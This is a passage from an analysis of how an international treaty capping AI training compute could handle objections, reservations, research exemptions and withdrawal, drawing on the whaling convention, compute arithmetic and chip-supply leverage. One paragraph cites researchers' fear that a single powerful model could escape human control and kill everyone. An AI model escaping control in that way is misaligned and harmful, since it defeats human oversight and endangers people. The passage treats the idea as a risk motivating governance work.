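A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a site for them, a signatory that wanted to stay ahead would have to be free of the cap before the site was finished. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Finke cites, the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but builders had completed one frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time.

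This reasoning considers only the departing signatory's race against an outsider. A notice period also gives the remaining parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months largely to allow time to remove and disable chips. The four-month figure could also go out of date quickly. Finke notes that construction may get faster, and that the calculation would change if the signatories could reliably detect or prevent a build-up of chips elsewhere.

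If no capable country remained outside, Finke would drop the right to withdraw. The main support for this advice is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. No party could end it before the last day of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone. The treaty shows that great powers will accept a weapons limit they cannot leave early if they know when it will end. But Finke reports that several parties violated it, some in spirit and others outright. A treaty without an exit clause can keep governments from leaving openly while some of them evade its limits.

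### A proposal with no exit terms

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow large training runs but require developers above a certain threshold to submit their models, security and management to audits. Government AI safety institutes would carry out the most sensitive tests, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it.

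Unlike some other plans, the proposal makes no exception for an international research laboratory or any other developer. It has no terms on withdrawal, reservations or objections. A list of recommendations can understandably omit these, but a treaty that did so would fall under the default rules of the Vienna Convention, which would leave both a reservation to the threshold and an attempt to withdraw open to dispute.

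The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review suggest that parties would constantly disagree about revision. Those that regulate training by its size set thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while two researchers who study such thresholds think it may need revising every couple of months. Leaving revision to technical institutes would make frequent changes possible, but the proposal includes no way to settle disagreements between the institutes.

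It is also unclear who would represent China, whose membership the authors consider essential. When they wrote in early 2025, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union had safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no official one, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did comparable work.

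## Applying the whaling clauses to a limit on AI training

Suppose an agreement caps AI training at 10^24 FLOP per model, and three-quarters of its members vote to lower the cap to 3 × 10^23 because algorithms have improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so this cut would cancel out about one year of algorithmic progress. One member with several large data centres votes against the cut and refuses to comply.

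Assume that the agreement takes its duties from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Members declare every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, admit inspectors, and keep all but their smallest clusters of AI chips at registered sites. Assume also that it copies its clauses on amendments, research and exit from the whaling convention. The refusing state then has four ways out:

| Route | What the state may train | What it still owes | When the others learn of it |
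|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to the amendment | Models up to the old cap of 10^24 FLOP, indefinitely | Declared runs, inspectors and chip controls, as before | At once, and again before each run |
| Leaving and rejoining with a reservation | Anything while outside; afterwards, whatever the reservation permits | Nothing while outside; afterwards, every duty the reservation does not cover | About six months before it leaves, but they see the reservation only when it rejoins |
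| Research permit | Anything it can call research | A report of the permit and yearly results, but no inspectors for that run | When it reports the permit, possibly after the run has finished |
| Withdrawal | Anything | Nothing under the agreement | About six months ahead; afterwards, only what it publishes or spies discover |

### How each route would work

If the secretariat sends out the new, lower cap on 1 March, the first deadline for objections is 30 May. The refusing state objects on 29 May, so the cap binds nobody until about 28 August, and other members may also object until then.

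The limit on the objector after August depends on how the members wrote the cap, because an objection only stops the new rule from applying. Whaling limits such as the one for 1973/74 covered a single season, so a government that objected to a new limit had no earlier limit still in force. If the AI cap is a standing rule, the old text still binds the objector, which may train models using up to 10^24 FLOP. If the members set a new cap each year, the objector has no cap for that year.

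A reservation can go further. Iceland's covers all of paragraph 10(e), and the refusing state could likewise enter a reservation to the whole clause that contains the cap, which would free it from both the old limit and the new one. But this takes longer, because after a vote in March the state cannot leave until 30 June of the following year. Unless it has also objected, the lower cap binds it in the meantime, starting on 30 May if no other member objects and in late August if one does.

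The research permit would be the easiest opt-out to abuse. A state could license one of its own laboratories to train a model with 10^25 FLOP to study how dangerous abilities emerge as models grow. This is a real scientific question that experiments on small models may not answer. A clause worded like Article VIII would exempt the run from inspection as well as from the cap. The laboratory could also use the finished model indefinitely for other purposes, much as Japan sold the meat from its research whaling.

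The test the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whaling permits would help here, because the state would have to show why its research question required 10^25 FLOP and not 10^23. But Australia's case against Japan took almost four years from filing to judgment.

A state that withdraws gives the other members a firm date and at least six months to prepare. It can use the same months to collect data, test its methods on small training runs and prepare a very large one to start on 1 July.

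### How much training fits into an objection period

Norway may open its minke season for no more than six months a year, so the 180 days for objections last about as long as a whaling season. A data centre can do far more in that time than a whaling fleet. Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and all work on one training run:

10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ 10^20 = 10^4 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

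10^20 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days

The data centre would reach the new cap of 3 × 10^23 in 50 minutes. At the old cap, it could complete eight runs a day, whereas Iceland's whalers killed about one fin whale a day in 2026 (93 in a 94-day season).

A rate of 10^15 operations a second is roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which no training run sustains. Scher and colleagues arrive at almost the same rate by assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic with chips running at half their peak speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a run to 10^24 FLOP takes about seven hours, and the total for 180 days falls to 6 × 10^26. These estimates leave out breakdowns and the months of preparation that a large run needs, but a state could do much of that preparation without breaking either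 cap.

The example is modest by current standards. Researchers measure data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The largest site in the world had about 100,000 in September 2024, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest sites has 81,000, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as many.

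| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 3.4 hours | 14 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Worked example | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.1 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 1.7 × 10^28 |

The column for 10^26 FLOP shows how long a current leading model may take to train. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its recent frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a tenth the size of the one in the example, could finish such a run in 116 days, which is within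 one objection period.

In the worked example, however, the old cap still applies during those 180 days. The refusing state could use its 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for about 1,550 separate runs, all within the size the members had already accepted. The delay matters mainly because algorithms would keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, they become about 1.7 times as efficient in half a year. By the time the new cap took effect, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what took about 5 × 10^23 at the time of the vote, so the threefold cut would in effect be less than twofold.

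The waiting period is much more dangerous when no earlier cap exists. If the members were adopting their first cap, as the whaling commission adopted its first general ban in 1982, a developer could spend all 180 days on a single training run. That run could be 16 times the size of the largest run that Anthropic describes as typical.

A short gap between leaving and rejoining would also matter more under a limit on AI training than under the whaling convention. Iceland would have gained little from one day outside the convention. In one day, Colossus 2 could perform 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a hundred times the old cap, and its host government would have no duty to declare the run while outside the agreement.

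A shorter deadline would not solve this. Even in ten days, the data centre in the example could perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and parliaments would have almost no time to consider an objection. The amount of training possible in any fixed period is also growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects the largest site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than three times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

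### The case for allowing opt-outs

An opt-out might persuade a government to sign when it would otherwise stay out, and a few governments matter far more than the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the United States would join only with a right to refuse later cuts to the limit, the other members would have to choose between an American limit of 10^24 FLOP and no American limit.

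An objector also remains under inspection, so the other members would know how many large runs it made, at which sites and with how many chips. If the state stayed outside the agreement, they would have to rely on intelligence. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size would need only 28 hours to reach the old cap, so a state could secretly exceed the cap on a smaller cluster that outsiders might not find.

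Finally, a government can reverse an objection without renegotiating anything. Peru withdrew its objection to the whaling moratorium within six months of the ban taking effect. Governments can also reverse a full withdrawal. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement on climate change after leaving it, although Finke notes that it gave notice to leave again four years later.

### Why one exemption may do more harm

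The harm from whaling grows with each whale killed. When Norway kills 400 minke whales under its objection to the ban, the whales that other countries spare are still alive. Three countries still hunt commercially, but the yearly catch is about 90 per cent lower than just before the ban.

A training cap may not work like this. Scher and colleagues fear that a single sufficiently powerful model could escape human control and kill everyone, so they argue that a breakout by anyone must not happen "even once". On this view, the danger depends much more on the largest training run than on the total amount of training.

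Suppose that, before the cut, 100 states each train one model at the cap, using 10^26 FLOP in total. If all but one of them obey the new cap, the total falls by 69 per cent, almost as much as with full compliance. The treaty has then worked very well by total compute, the measure that suits whaling. But the largest run is still 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty has achieved nothing by the measure that Scher and colleagues consider decisive.

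People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe can argue that its harms, like those of whaling, are gradual. Fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs probably grow with the number of capable models and how widely people use them. If these are the main harms, one exempt state does limited damage, and the whaling comparison is better than it first appears. Governments that disagree about catastrophic risk will therefore also disagree about whether an opt-out is safe, and the wording of a treaty cannot resolve that disagreement.

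Even on the catastrophic view, refusing to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP might be harmless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, and they chose a low cap to leave a margin. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the old cap. But better algorithms keep shrinking that margin, so the objection becomes more dangerous each year it stands, even if the objector never trains a larger model. Sometimes the margin shrinks faster than average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

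The harm from whaling isn't purely additive either. If a population is small enough, a few more deaths can prevent its recovery. Countries that opted out largely avoided this because their whalers mostly took minke whales, which were abundant.

### Whether rivals would follow

The second objection period lets members respond to an objection with their own. In an AI agreement, this could undo the cut in training, because if either the United States or China objected, the other would probably object too. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI, so if only one of them held back for six months, that lead could mostly disappear or nearly double.

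This also makes the first objection less attractive. If China is certain to match an American objection, the United States gains no advantage over China by objecting. It would object only if it preferred both countries to have the higher cap. The second period can therefore discourage a government that mainly wants to get ahead, but not one that thinks the lower cap is a mistake.

The whaling record shows little sign that one country's objection led others to object. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea opposed the moratorium but did not file objections, and no other country joined Norway's objection in 1985. However, the stakes were much smaller than they would be with AI training, since Norway's minke hunt did not threaten South Korea's security.

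### What an opt-out leaves behind

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost and, with enough chips, run the model anywhere. If one state were exempt, every other state could therefore obtain models that its own developers were not allowed to train. Whale meat is much harder to pass on, because the buying state needs its own exemption from the trade rules.

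A model's weights would also outlast the exemption under which it was trained. When Japan stopped commercial whaling, the hunting ended, but if the refusing state withdrew its objection after two years, it would still have every model it had trained. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using a model once its developer has published the weights. Being able to withdraw an objection is therefore much less useful for AI training than it is for whaling.

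The members could reduce this problem by forbidding an objector to publish or export the weights of any model above the new cap. This ban would be only as effective as the objector's computer security, and the objector could still use the models itself.

### Would a treaty without opt-outs do better?

The states that most need to be bound by a training limit are the most likely to object to it, and they would probably keep using their exemptions because demand for AI chips is growing rapidly.

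Removing the opt-outs would not necessarily bind these states. They might sign and cheat, or they might refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan later tested nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty.

The evidence that a right to exit prevents cheating is weak, though. No party has used the exit clause in the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated the treaty. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals may prefer a secret breach to a lawful exit, because an exit gives them reason to respond. With AI, too, the refusing state may gain more from a secret training run at 10^25 FLOP than from open permission to train at 10^24.

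An opt-out is most useful to a government that openly disagrees with a rule and does not want to be caught breaking it. Such a government would clearly do better to refuse a threefold cut and keep the inspectors than to leave the agreement. A right to refuse any cap at all would be much harder to defend, because the agreement's only effect on the largest developers would then be to publicise what they were doing.

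### Keeping the old cap in force for an objector

The simplest improvement is for the agreement to say that an objector stays under the last cap it accepted. This would remove the uncertainty about yearly limits and prevent uncapped training during the objection period. It would also stop a government from escaping all caps by objecting to one cut.

The protection would weaken with time. If the members cut the cap to a third every year and the state objected every time, after three years it could train models 27 times as large as the other members could. The agreement could make each objection lapse after a year unless the state renewed it and explained why. Norway's objection has lasted since 1982 partly because Norway has never had to renew or explain it.

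Members adopting their first cap have no earlier limit to fall back on. They could agree on a temporary limit, equal to the size of the largest training run so far, that applies from the day they sign.

### Reasons, review and substitutes

The members could also require a state that objects to give reasons and defend them before a panel, as the South Pacific fisheries convention does. The state might argue that algorithms had improved by less than the members claimed. That question is narrower and easier to answer than whether AI is dangerous, and the panel could investigate it by comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same result.

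A panel on the South Pacific timetable takes up to 135 days from the original notice to report. That delay is acceptable if the old cap stays in force, but without that cap the data centre in the example could perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP before the panel reported.

It is harder to say what an objector could offer as a substitute. Tighter security for weights would reduce theft but not the risk from the model itself. A limit on measured ability would be a closer substitute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor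 AI behaviour well enough.

Better algorithms reach the same loss with less computation, so a treaty that limited loss would not need a new vote each time algorithms improved, and a state would have fewer amendments to object to. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A state could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. A limit on loss is also harder to enforce in advance than a limit on computation, because an inspector can estimate the FLOP of a planned run from the chips and the schedule, whereas the developer measures the loss as the run proceeds.

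### Opt-outs from technical rules only

Another compromise would make the cap binding on everyone and allow objections only to reporting and technical rules, but this could make the agreement harder to enforce. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members update a register of their chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A state that objected to those rules would still be bound by the cap, but nobody could check whether it was complying.

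Norway, in reverse, rejected the catch limit but kept the duty to report, so the whaling commission at least knows roughly how many whales Norway catches. This arrangement is the better one for an AI agreement. Objections to technical rules would be safe only where they did not affect verification, such as objections to the format of a report.

### Chip supply as the price of an objection

The United States got Japan to give up its objection to the whaling moratorium by threatening its access to American fishing grounds. Advanced AI chips might offer similar leverage because their supply chain is unusually narrow. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. Their draft agreement already presumes that members will refuse to sell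 AI chips to non-members.

Members could stop selling new chips to an objecting state for as long as its objection stood. The cut-off would have to be automatic, since American presidents repeatedly declined to impose sanctions on whaling countries when the decision was left to them. It would also have to be a lighter penalty than the one for leaving the agreement. If an objector lost its entire chip supply and a departing state lost no more than that, the objector would have a reason to leave, because leaving would also free it from inspections.

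A data centre keeps working after chip deliveries stop, whereas Japan's fleet needed a new fishing allocation each year. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the year after a cut-off. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so the threat of a cut-off would matter to a government that wanted a lasting AI industry, but it would hardly deter one that wanted a single very large training run. A state that expected a cut-off could also stockpile chips before objecting. For a similar reason, the draft lets its council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

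### Which states depend on others for chips

The threat would be strongest against countries that host large data centres but make no advanced chips. Epoch AI lists a site in the United Arab Emirates due to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in 2028. A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia was due to reach 490,000 in October 2026. These countries have few alternatives to American designs. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

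China is a harder case. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. China is also renting the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign data centres this year and may rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Host countries could end those rentals much faster than the chips already in China would wear out.

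But the United States has already used much of this leverage, as it had with Japan's fishing rights by 1988. It cannot threaten to withhold chips that its export controls already keep from China. China has also found ways around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, as many as in the worked example. According to a report covered by Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, the restrictions had helped Chinese companies remove weak points in their supply chain.

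The United States might do better to offer chips than to threaten to withhold them. It could relax its chip controls if China accepted the lower cap, and restore them if China objected. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts a middle course. Stricter enforcement would leave fewer chips to withhold later, while looser controls would give China time to stockpile them.

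Nobody is in a good position to punish the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and would be among the most likely objectors. But American chipmakers get more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that self-sufficiency is unrealistic but that the United States could greatly reduce China's leverage by diversifying its suppliers and building reserves.

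China could therefore threaten the United States in return. The political scientist Henry Farrell warns that everyone becomes less secure when every country tries to exploit such weak points (*The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, 2026). A chip embargo over a training cap might start a wider trade conflict and damage the cooperation that inspections require. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the other governments with the most leverage, rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to cut off its supplies if it refuses a lower cap.
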